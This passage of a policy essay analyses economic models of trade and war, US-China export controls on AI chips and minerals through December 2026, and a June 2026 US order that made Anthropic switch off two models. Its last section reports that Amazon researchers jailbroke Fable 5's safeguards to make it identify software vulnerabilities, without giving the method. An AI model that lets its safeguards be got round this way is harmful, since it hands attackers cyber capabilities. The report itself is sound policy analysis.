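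A large country can gain from a tariff because buying less pushes down the prices that foreign suppliers charge. Leaving out the risk of war, Mayer and colleagues' model puts the best American tariff on China at 13%, on top of whatever was in place in 2018. Including that risk lowers it to 8%.

The 8% figure assumes that any dispute in 2018 was certain to end peacefully. Mayer and colleagues started from this assumption because nobody can measure η, the chance of a peaceful settlement, and they then tried other values. If the chance was 70% or lower, a modest tariff begins to bring a geopolitical gain, because war is likely enough to make reducing its economic cost worthwhile. The best tariff returns to the full 13% only if the chance was below 60%. The model's case against decoupling therefore depends on diplomacy usually working, and someone who thinks that a serious dispute with China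 would probably lead to war can use the same model to argue for decoupling.

Mayer and colleagues' model also leaves out anything a rival might learn from a tariff. ESSEC Knowledge's *Economic Decoupling and National Interest* presents Damien Besancenot and Radu Vranceanu's counter-argument that costly decoupling can signal resolve and so support deterrence. A government that accepts economic losses to reduce its dependence may look readier to resist an attack.

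Thoenig's estimates for Russia and Ukraine, from a simpler version of the model, give some idea of its accuracy. As Ukraine shifted its trade elsewhere, its opportunity cost of war with Russia fell from 18% of consumption in the mid-1990s to less than 9% in 2018. The estimated chance of settling a dispute was 100% until 2014 and 94% by 2018. The estimates move in the right direction, but Thoenig published them after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, and a 6% risk of failing to settle a dispute would have alarmed few people beforehand.

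### Trade with everyone else

A country that trades heavily with a rival has less to lose from war if it can trade with others instead. Martin, Mayer and Thoenig built this into an earlier version of the bargaining model in *Make trade not war?* (2005), a working paper that became a much-cited article in 2008. They tested it on disputes between 1948 and 2001 and found that trade between two countries made war between them less likely, while trade with third countries made it more likely.

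The second effect can outweigh the first. Between 1960 and 2000, for the typical pair of countries less than 2,000 kilometres apart, trade relative to the size of the economy grew by 181% between the two countries and by 121% with the rest of the world. The 2005 version estimates that these changes together raised the probability of war by 16%.

A second supplier protects a buyer against threats from the first, but for the same reason it makes war with the first supplier less costly. The game models of coercion count a better fallback as a gain for the buyer because they leave out the risk of war. This omission hardly matters if the first supplier is an ally, since war is so unlikely. If it is a rival, diversification may protect the buyer from threats but weaken its restraint about going to war, and perhaps the rival's too.

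However, the evidence on third countries is much weaker than the evidence on direct trade. Jong-Wha Lee and Ju Hyun Pyun reached the opposite conclusion in 2016. Their study of 243,225 observations of country pairs from 1950 to 2000 found that openness to world trade also promotes peace, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Free Trade and Peace* (2019). The Cato Institute's *Does Trade Integration Contribute to Peace?* adds that this benefit was larger for distant countries, while direct trade mattered more for neighbours.

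In *Trade and War, Revisited* (2025), Ito repeated Martin and colleagues' analysis for 1976 to 2014. Both effects appeared when Ito compared trade and disputes in the same year, but neither was statistically significant with trade from four years earlier, which the 2008 article had used to rule out reverse causation. Martin and colleagues had also used tariff preferences for poor countries in the way that Feng and colleagues used aviation. Ito found that their code contained values such as 5 and 8 for a variable that could only be 0, 1 or 2, and the method stopped working once these were corrected.

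In Ito's own analysis, the link between trade and peace was strongest between democracies, which is a different problem for the idea that trade brings peace. For two democracies, doubling trade was associated with a fall of at most 0.05 percentage points in the yearly chance of a dispute, about a tenth of the average rate in the data. For a democracy and an authoritarian state, such as the United States and China, the association was only about a quarter as strong. For two authoritarian states, there was no clear association. Ito suggests that voters can punish a government for fighting an important trading partner, whereas the Chinese Communist Party does not have to win elections.

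This is hard to reconcile with Feng and colleagues' finding that some of the largest benefits were in China and Myanmar. Their study is better evidence of cause and effect, because Ito had no outside influence on trade to use. But the disagreement is a good reason not to apply the 30% figure directly to the United States and China.

### The objection from 1914

Martin and colleagues show that world trade and military conflict tended to rise and fall together between 1870 and 1930, and moved in opposite directions only after that. In the First World War, several of Europe's most closely connected economies fought each other for four years, although the writer Norman Angell had argued shortly before it that economic interdependence had made war between great powers too costly to pursue.

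The war disproved the idea that trade makes a great war impossible, but not the idea that trade makes war less likely, since unlikely things sometimes happen. The long-run pattern doesn't disprove that idea either, because it has all the problems of cause and effect that the modern studies try to avoid. Lost trade was also a substantial part of the cost of such wars. Glick and Taylor estimate that it added roughly a third to the cost of the Second World War for the countries that fought in it.

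Even so, 1914 is a serious objection to relying on modern statistics. People most fear a great-power war between the United States and China, and Feng and colleagues' data contain nothing on the scale of either world war. Most of the disputes in such data are much smaller, and leaders may give trade more weight in a border clash than in a war they believe will decide their country's future. In 1914, some German leaders also thought that Russia would soon be too strong to fight, which is a motive for preventive war that trade does nothing to remove.

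### From total trade to chips and minerals

All the main estimates measure total trade between countries, or its share of the economy, so a dollar of gallium counts the same as a dollar of furniture. Suppose a government bans exports of chips that make up 2% of its trade with a rival. If the effect Feng and colleagues found applied equally to every dollar of trade, the risk of conflict would rise by about 1%, for example from 2% to 2.02% a year. The same calculation would show almost no increase for gallium, a far smaller market, even though losing access to either good could stop a factory or hold back an army.

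Flores (2020) points out in *Trade Patterns as a Source of Militarized Conflict* that research on trade and war has concentrated on how much countries trade and mostly ignored what they trade. Thoenig warns that simple trade models may underestimate the cost of losing rare earths or advanced chips. Mayer and colleagues do model how a shortage spreads from one industry to others, but they leave policies for individual sectors to future research. Ito came somewhat closer to AI inputs by measuring how much countries use each other's parts in their exports. The study found that deeper supply chains were associated with fewer disputes between democracies, but the association mostly disappeared between authoritarian states.

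*Microchips and sneakers* (Zeng 2024) examines how the security externality of trade, meaning the effect of trade gains on military power, changes the risk of war. A country that has grown stronger through trade may decide that war is worth the economic disruption, because the disruption eventually ends while a gain in territory may last. Zeng argues that trade in strategic goods can promote peace at first, but that this benefit fades as the weaker country gets better at turning its gains into military power. Zeng's statistical tests support this argument for pairs of countries whose power is not extremely unequal.

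The studies of total trade can't show whether, for AI chips, this effect would outweigh the restraint from trade. Their data end in 2014 or earlier, before the current AI race, and contain no case in which an imported technology changed the military balance within a few years. Mayer and colleagues treat military strength as fixed and known to both sides, so their model doesn't cover a rival that is catching up quickly.

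AI might affect the risk of war more through secrecy than through trade. Governments hide what their military AI can do, so leaders on each side may have very different private beliefs about how a war would go. In Mayer and colleagues' formula, that would mean a larger η. If η rose 10% above the highest level at which settlement is certain, the chance of settlement would fall to 83%. A 25% increase in trade costs lowered that chance by only three percentage points. Nobody has estimated how much AI would raise η, but even a modest increase could outweigh the restraint trade provides.

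The evidence is more useful for comparing broad and narrow policies. It counts against broad cuts in trade with a rival to reduce dependence on a few inputs, since most of that trade creates no chokepoint and may help keep the peace. CSIS makes the same distinction and accepts the case for narrow efforts to build spare capacity. For example, a government could subsidise a gallium refinery without noticeably changing its total trade with China.

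These studies are mostly irrelevant to dependence on an ally. A European ministry that rents an American model is worried far more about losing access than about war with the United States. Ordinary trade statistics would not record the rental as trade in goods. Aizenman and colleagues find that over the past decade governments have increasingly used economic coercion in place of military confrontation. Trade could therefore reduce armed disputes while giving governments more ways to pressure each other, and a study that counts only armed disputes would show this as an improvement.

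## What happened when chips and minerals were withheld, 2022 to 2026

US and Chinese export controls since October 2022 show the effects of withholding a few critical goods, which total trade figures can't capture. The US government has restricted sales of AI chips and the machines that make them, and China has restricted minerals that go into chips, motors and weapons. Both governments have also relaxed or suspended some of their rules.

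### Chips, then minerals

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to require licences for shipments to China of AI chips above certain performance limits and of tools for making advanced chips. It planned to refuse most applications. The rules also covered many chips that foreign factories make with American technology. Without that provision, Chinese designers could have kept ordering the same chips from TSMC.

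The first limits depended partly on how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia slowed those links, left the processing power almost intact and sold the modified chips to China as the A800 and H800. BIS closed this loophole in October 2023, and Nvidia then designed the H20, which was poor for training models but good for running finished ones. The Netherlands and Japan added their own controls on chipmaking machines in 2023, and the United States restricted high-bandwidth memory in December 2024.

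China began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium in August 2023 and later added graphite and antimony, a metal used in ammunition and flame retardants. On 3 December 2024, the day after the American export controls on memory chips, it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

### The escalation and truce of 2025

In April 2025, during a tariff war, China started requiring licences for seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. The US government stopped sales of the H20 chip to China the same month but allowed them again three months later, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In May, the US government also told the leading suppliers of chip-design software to stop serving Chinese customers. At talks in London in June, China promised to speed up magnet licences, and the United States lifted the software restriction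 in early July.

Three months later the two governments escalated again. At the end of September BIS published the Affiliates Rule, which extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to any firm in which those companies held a stake of at least 50%. On 9 October China widened its rare-earth controls to cover goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) points out that the United States had long applied this kind of control to semiconductors. Donald Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff. Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea on 30 October, and both governments suspended their newest measures for about a year.

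The United States then relaxed an older control. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a chip one generation behind its best, if the US government received 25% of the revenue. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for such sales with case-by-case review. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the government tied this change to a 25% tariff on the chips when they pass through the United States on their way to China.

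### The position in December 2026

The truce has lasted through short extensions. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that on 9 November 2026 China extended the suspension of its October 2025 controls by two months. The United States likewise extended its suspension of the Affiliates Rule through BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026).

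A week later, as the president was leaving for a summit with Xi in Shenzhen, the Trump administration issued a new chip rule. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) links the timing to reports that the Commerce Department had ignored smuggling. According to the official announcement from BIS (2026), the rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from using data centres abroad to get round the controls. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains the details. Exporters now need a licence if they know that their chips will go into a data centre that provides significant compute to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is 12 million units of processing performance, or about 760 H200s. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Advanced chips for Singapore,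 Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil also need a licence, unless the buyer is American.

The summit on 19 November ended without a new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026). China had threatened countermeasures against the new rule (China Money Network, *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties*, 2026). Five days later it nevertheless extended the suspension of its gallium, germanium and antimony ban (International Business Times, *China Gives US Chipmakers Two-Month Lifeline*, 2026).

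| Control | Start | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US licences for leading AI chips and chipmaking tools | October 2022 | In force; H200-class chips get case-by-case review |
| US Affiliates Rule | September 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| US licences for overseas data centres that serve Chinese firms | November 2026 | In force |
| Chinese licences for gallium and germanium | August 2023 | In force |
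| Chinese ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the US | December 2024 | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Chinese licences for seven rare earths and their magnets | April 2025 | In force |
| Chinese controls on five more rare earths and on foreign-made goods | October 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

The truce therefore lifted only some of the restrictions. The seven elements that still need licences include dysprosium and terbium, which help magnets stay strong when hot and are used in both missiles and electric cars. The order of December 2024 also banned exports of dual-use goods, those with both civilian and military uses, to American military users. China left that part in force when it suspended the general ban in 2025. An American chipmaker can buy Chinese gallium with a licence, but an American arms producer may still get none.

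### Chinese chips: fewer and weaker

Chinese factories have no EUV lithography machines, so SMIC makes advanced chips with older ones, printing the finest layers in several passes, which takes longer and spoils more chips. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Kessler had an interest in showing that the controls worked, but Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, said the same month that the company's best chips were a generation behind American ones.

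Huawei makes up for weak chips by connecting more of them. The research firm SemiAnalysis compared Huawei's CloudMatrix system, which has 384 processors, with an Nvidia system that has 72. Huawei's system had about 1.7 times the computing power but used almost four times the electricity. China can accept the higher electricity use because it has been adding power plants quickly. But it is short of chips, and Huawei's system needs more than three times as many as Nvidia's to do the same work.

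Some of Huawei's chips came from foreign factories. Gregory Allen of CSIS reported in 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million of the silicon pieces for Huawei's processors, because intermediaries had concealed the customer. Each of Huawei's newer processors uses two of these pieces, so that is enough for about a million processors. A count of Huawei processors can therefore overstate what China can make on its own.

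Export controls on chipmaking machines probably matter more in the long run than controls on chips, because a country that could make good chips in quantity would not need to import them. The machine controls have also held up better, because an EUV machine is the size of a bus, needs constant servicing and has only one manufacturer, which makes it much harder to smuggle than a chip. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine. It had not yet made working chips, and people close to the project thought 2030 was a realistic date for that.

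### Smuggled and rented chips

In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because there are no public records of smuggled chips. If the middle estimate is about right, smugglers brought in about 70% as many chips in 2024 as Huawei could make in 2025, and the smuggled chips were better than Huawei's.

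Nvidia used to play down chip smuggling. On 3 December 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Huang had never acknowledged this before, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He did not say how many chips were involved. In his written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he denied that Nvidia had sold restricted chips to anyone it believed was diverting them, and said that no company could stop smuggling alone.

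Senators of both parties asked Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang about Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). The case shows how slowly enforcement can work. American investigators began looking into Megaspeed in 2024, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). They asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month. The Commerce Department blacklisted the company on 24 November 2026, about two years after the investigation began. Huang says Nvidia did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips, and the blacklisting rests on a risk of diversion, not on a court's finding.

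Chinese companies have also used foreign chips without moving them to China. A developer in Beijing can rent a data centre in Malaysia, train a model there and bring home the finished file. For about a year, American policy made it easier to set up such data centres. In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system from the last days of the Biden administration. This left exporters unsure whether Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries still needed licences. BIS (2026) told exporters on 31 May 2026 that these subsidiaries did. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that it is unclear how many chips were shipped in the meantime, and that the guidance did not require data centres to stop using them. The November 2026 rule also covers data centres that Chinese companies rent from other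 owners.

### Permission to buy

EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) describes licences that BIS granted for Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Kessler pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster. If all of the approved chips had arrived, they would have far outnumbered those smuggled in a year, but the records list them as approved and not shipped.

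Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the third quarter of its financial year and then stopped shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). At a guessed price of $30,000 a chip, that would be about 80,000 chips, or a tenth of the number approved.

In 2025 Chinese regulators also questioned Nvidia about possible security weaknesses in the H20 and discouraged companies from buying it, partly to make room for domestic chips. Because China turned down some chips it could have had, it is difficult to blame the shortage entirely on American controls. The decision also suggests that Chinese leaders care about more than the number of chips they have this year. In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that no further restrictions on older Nvidia chips were necessary (ABC News, *Treasury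 secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports*, 2026).

### What Chinese developers say

Chinese developers have complained about the shortage. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI company DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money. DeepSeek wrote in its December 2025 technical report on V3.2 that the model had less world knowledge than the leading closed models because the company had used less compute to train it. Justin Lin, who then led the Qwen models at the Chinese company Alibaba, said in January 2026 that serving customers took up most of his team's compute, while American rivals could use far more for research.

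Such statements are better evidence than most, because a company has little to gain from telling customers that a shortage has hurt its product. But a developer may want to persuade its government to provide more chips, or to be seen doing well with few. None of the statements includes a figure for how much better the models would have been without the shortage.

### The lag of Chinese models

The gap between the best Chinese models and the best American models on public sale is short. In "How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?" (December 2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. For cybersecurity, the research group Epoch AI reported a longer gap in "Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber" (October 2026). Both compare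 open models with closed ones, which is close to comparing China with the United States because the best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American. However, American laboratories also have stronger models that they have not released.

Opponents of the controls often cite the short lag as proof that they failed. But when AI improves quickly, even a large shortage of compute produces a lag of only a few months. Suppose that two developers know the same methods and that the leader has *r* times as much compute as the follower. If each developer's effective compute, which counts both extra chips and better methods, grows by a factor *g* every year, the follower reaches the leader's present level after

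12 × log *r* / log *g* months.

The compute behind leading models has been quadrupling about every year. Assuming better methods also cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year, *g* is 12. A follower with a quarter of the leader's compute is then less than seven months behind, and one with a tenth is eleven months behind. Raschka's three-month lag would mean that the leader has about 1.9 times as much compute as the follower, and Epoch AI's lag of six to seven months would mean almost four times as much. The real shortage could be larger if Chinese developers use their chips more efficiently than American developers do.

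A follower can also train its models on answers from the leader's models, a technique called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of doing this with millions of answers collected through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Distillation takes much less compute than developing the same abilities from scratch, so it would shorten the follower's lag. It would not let the follower take the lead, because it can only copy models that already exist.

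The controls never cut off supply completely. Chinese developers trained their models partly on chips bought before the rules tightened, on weaker chips that Nvidia designed for them, and on rented or smuggled chips. Their lag therefore reflects leaky controls and may be a poor guide to what strict controls would do.

A model's score also doesn't measure how many copies of it a country can run. Compute limits how many intelligence reports an agency can process in a day, or how many networks its agents can search for weaknesses at once. Two countries with equally good models could have very different capabilities if one had five times as many chips. A gap of a few months between models can also matter a great deal in some tasks. In the cyber tests of July 2026, Kimi K3 completed the simulated attack far less often than the best closed models.

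None of this proves that the controls worked, because nobody knows how Chinese developers would have done with unrestricted chips. American developers also had more money and an earlier start, so the lag might have been just as long without the controls.

### Mineral prices and detours

The mineral controls raised prices outside China. Germanium rose from just over $1,000 a kilogram at the start of 2023 to nearly $5,000 in September 2025. Within a month of the April 2025 controls, the European price of dysprosium tripled to $850 a kilogram, and that of terbium rose from $965 to $3,000. Prices inside China rose much less, which gave Chinese manufacturers an advantage over foreign ones.

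American buyers also found indirect routes, as Chinese chip buyers did. Reuters found that the United States imported 3,834 tonnes of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico between December 2024 and April 2025, more than in almost the whole of the previous three years. Neither country mines much antimony, and at least one of the exporters belonged to a Chinese company, so much of the metal probably came from China despite the ban. Chinese authorities began a campaign against smuggling in May 2025.

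Chipmakers seem to have kept producing while paying more for gallium and germanium. A chip needs so little of either that manufacturers can absorb even a fivefold price increase, and indirect imports and small stocks kept buyers from running out while the ban lasted.

### Magnets, car plants and weapons

The rare-earth controls did more damage because manufacturers had little time to prepare. China's magnet exports fell to about 1,200 tonnes in May 2025, roughly three-quarters less than a year earlier. Ford closed its Explorer plant in Chicago for a week that month, and Suzuki suspended production of its Swift car in Japan. These stoppages came within two months of the new rule, which required licences for exports rather than banning them, because China was slow to issue the licences.

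Exports recovered after the June agreement, to about 3,200 tonnes that month and more than 6,000 in August. Arms producers benefited less. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in August 2025 that a drone-parts maker supplying the American armed forces had delayed orders by up to two months while it looked for magnets from outside China. One supplier had been offered samarium, a rare earth used in magnets for missiles and jet engines, at sixty times the usual price.

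The controls could hurt weapons production even during a truce because applicants for a licence must state who will use the goods. An arms producer has to reveal its customers to the Chinese government or go without the goods. The licensing system therefore gives China information as well as a means of denial, which resembles Farrell and Newman's panopticon effect. It is hard to tell how many weapons deliveries the controls delayed, since defence ministries and their contractors rarely publish such delays.

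### New mines and magnet plants

Other countries responded by building their own supply. Their efforts show how differently the stages of production behave:

| Project | Product | Planned or actual output |
|---|---|---|
| Lynas, Malaysia | Separated dysprosium and terbium | First output in May and June 2025 |
| Neo Performance Materials, Estonia | Magnets | Opened September 2025, with capacity for 2,000 tonnes a year at first |
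| MP Materials, United States | Magnets | 10,000 tonnes a year in total, after a second plant starts in 2028 |
| Alcoa and partners, Australia | Gallium | 100 tonnes a year planned |

Lynas was quick because it already had a mine and a refinery, and only needed equipment to separate two more elements. The gallium project has a similar advantage, since the metal comes from an existing alumina refinery. The project's planned output is about five times what American users consume. Magnet plants take several years to build, and their output is still small compared with the 58,000 tonnes of magnets that China exported in 2024. MP Materials' full capacity would replace about a sixth of that.

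Money was as much an obstacle as time. In July 2025 the US Defense Department agreed to invest $400 million in MP Materials, ensure that buyers took all the magnets from the new plant, and guarantee the company at least $110 a kilogram for its main rare-earth product for ten years. The market price was then around $60. The price guarantee protects MP Materials if Chinese refiners undercut it. In February 2026 the US government also announced a $12 billion mineral stockpile, funded mainly by a government loan. A stockpile is faster to set up than a mine, but it has to be filled while China is still selling.

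### Nexperia

Nexperia is a Dutch company that makes simple chips, such as diodes and transistors, most of which cost a few cents. Its Chinese owner, Wingtech, had been on the American blacklist since December 2024. On 29 September 2025 the US government announced the Affiliates Rule, which would have extended the restrictions to Nexperia. The next day the Dutch government took the power to block the company's major decisions, saying it feared the Chinese management would move technology and production out of Europe. On 4 October China barred Nexperia's Chinese plant from exporting.

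Nexperia made most of its wafers, the silicon discs that hold the circuits, in Europe, but it sent about 70% of them to China for cutting and packaging. The export ban therefore stopped European chips from reaching European factories. Honda halted production at a plant in Mexico at the end of October and cut production in the United States and Canada. It later estimated that the shortage would reduce its operating profit by ¥150 billion (around $1 billion), about half the value of Nexperia's annual chip sales of about $2 billion.

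Carmakers couldn't quickly replace Nexperia's diodes and transistors, even though other companies make similar ones, because they test each part for safety before using it, which takes months. They also kept small stocks to save money. A car needs hundreds of these chips, and a factory can't finish it if one kind is missing. The dispute is direct evidence for Akimitsu's point about rare earths, that a low price is a poor guide to the damage a shortage can do. A defence ministry that looks only for expensive or advanced imports would overlook parts like these. Military equipment contains many of them, and armed forces often take even longer than carmakers to approve a new part.

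The dispute also hurt the Chinese plant, which was running out of chips to package after Nexperia's Dutch headquarters stopped sending it wafers in late October. China began to allow exports for civilian use in November, after the Trump–Xi meeting, and the Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November. This quick political settlement did not restore the supply chain. The company's Dutch and Chinese halves remained in conflict, and some customers had to buy wafers from one and arrange packaging with the other.

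### Who conceded what

China's mineral controls won concessions quickly. The London agreement came about ten weeks after China imposed rare-earth controls in April 2025, and the United States gave up its restriction on chip-design software. The meeting in South Korea came about three weeks after China's October controls, and the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule. The United States also got concessions in return. It got magnets in June, and in November China suspended its new controls and its gallium ban.

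In both agreements, each government gave up mainly its newest measures. The core American controls on leading chips and chipmaking machines stayed, and so did China's licensing requirements for gallium, germanium and the seven rare earths. Gowa's reasoning would predict this if new measures are partly for bargaining while older ones have a military purpose.

Permission to sell the H200 is the most important exception. Trump announced it about five weeks after the South Korea meeting, and China's mineral threat may have contributed to the decision. But Nvidia had also lobbied for the change, and the US government stood to earn 25% of the sales, so the decision would have been attractive even without Chinese pressure.

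China's leverage looked weaker in November 2026. The United States tightened its control of overseas data centres and blacklisted Megaspeed and an Alibaba subsidiary, yet China extended the suspensions of its mineral export controls. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero told China Money Network that China needed to stop the "spiral of additional export controls". Chinese leaders may also have been saving the threat of a cut-off for the negotiations before January. Because the extensions last only two months, buyers have to keep planning for a cut-off, and China can threaten one again without announcing a new policy.

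### Did the chokepoints wear out?

China and the United States each found some fallbacks within weeks, such as smuggled chips, rented data centres and antimony from Thailand. These were expensive and unreliable, but they did not require new factories. Proper replacements take years to build, and neither country had finished by December 2026. China still had no EUV machines, and the United States could not get enough heavy rare earths and magnets from outside China.

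The chokepoints have weakened at different rates. Nvidia lost most of its business in China. Huang said in October 2025 that its share of the advanced chip market there had fallen from 95% to zero, though licensed sales in 2026 brought some of the business back for a while. China's share of rare-earth refining has fallen by only a few percentage points, and is still large enough for China to stop foreign factories by withholding supplies. ASML still has its monopoly on EUV machines. Withholding a product weakens a chokepoint fastest when customers can switch to a somewhat worse alternative, as Chinese companies could with Huawei's chips.

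Supporters of the American controls argue that the controls delayed China. It has had to build its AI industry with fewer and weaker chips, and developers there say this has slowed them down. A delay can be valuable even if China eventually makes everything itself, as long as the United States and its allies use the time to improve their defences or move production out of Taiwan. On this view, the main mistakes were gaps in the rules, which let Nvidia sell slightly weakened chips to China for a year and left enforcement against the overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies uncertain for another year.

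Critics reply that the controls gave China's chip industry a large group of customers with no better choice, which subsidies alone had not done. Chinese AI companies had little reason to put up with Huawei's chips and software before 2022, but afterwards they had to, and their orders paid for improvements. This is the mechanism behind the model in which excessively strict controls backfire. But China had made self-sufficiency in chips a national goal by 2015, so it would have tried to replace American chips anyway. The controls probably both made Chinese companies more willing to buy domestic chips and made those chips harder to manufacture.

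Both readings can be right over different periods. The shortage was immediate, while the Chinese investment will pay off around 2030 or later, if it pays off at all. The delay matters more if the next few years decide the military balance in AI, but the Chinese industry that the controls helped to create is the greater concern if the competition lasts decades.

China faces a similar choice with minerals. Its export controls helped it win two agreements in 2025, but they also led the American government to pay nearly twice the market price for rare earths from a domestic mine. Most of the new plants will depend on such support for years. If China keeps exporting and prices fall, governments may lose interest in supporting the plants, so a long truce could protect China's chokepoint better than another embargo would.

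## The withdrawal of two American models in June 2026

Hosted AI models are even easier to withhold than chips or minerals. On 12 June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models worldwide, including for users in closely allied countries. The controls lasted 18 days. A few months earlier, the Pentagon had begun removing Anthropic's models from its own systems, so armed forces can lose a domestic supplier too.

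### Eighteen days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and was open to everyone. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and the company offered it only to trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity, through Project Glasswing. Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls* puts the number of these organisations at around 50.

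Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, and disabled both models within hours. A second letter from Lutnick on 26 June exempted "certain trusted partners" from the controls on Mythos 5. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that these partners were more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

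| From | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Everyone | Around 50 trusted organisations |
| Evening of 12 June | Nobody | Nobody |
| 26 June | Nobody | More than 100 approved American institutions |
| 1 July | Everyone | Approved American institutions, with wider access still under discussion on 30 June |

American institutions got Mythos 5 back first, and that order matters to allies as much as the length of the interruption. When the controls ended, Anthropic was still working with the government to restore the model to its other partners, including foreign ones, so some of them may have waited longer than 18 days. Lutnick had also reserved the right to change the list of approved institutions "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

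### Why a rule about foreigners stopped everyone

Lutnick's first letter was an "is-informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell a single company that particular exports need a licence from now on. American export rules usually take effect after the government has published a draft and invited comments, and BIS can avoid that delay by sending such a letter. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, notes that BIS had already used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

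The order covered access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. It reached people inside the country through the deemed-export rule, which treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. The order took effect immediately, and Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for any breach, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut out Americans as well.

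This meant the order also hurt the United States, which probably helped to end it quickly. A company that could verify nationality could cut off only foreigners. The approved list of 26 June already worked somewhat like that, since it restored access for American institutions while most of the world waited. In the coercion game, better identity checks would lower *k*, the supplier's own loss from a cut-off, so the next cut-off could be easier to sustain.

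Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, identifies two legal grounds for the controls. A 2018 law allows the Commerce Department to put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation allows BIS to require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for all foreigners worldwide.

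It is also doubtful whether using a model over the internet is an export at all, because the model's parameters never leave the company's servers. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if BIS clearly had that power. Rozenshtein still considers the government's position plausible. The regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use a controlled item, and a model's answers about cyberattacks might qualify.

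An American customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, and members of Congress questioned it in a letter of 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). These challenges should give foreign buyers little reassurance, because the order worked on the evening it arrived and courts take months. To cut off access for a short time, the government needs only enough legal authority to make a company afraid to disobey.

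### Two accounts of the cause

The government and Anthropic agree on how the dispute began. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way to get round Fable 5's safeguards (a jailbreak) so that it would identify software vulnerabilities. The government was alarmed when it learned of their report.

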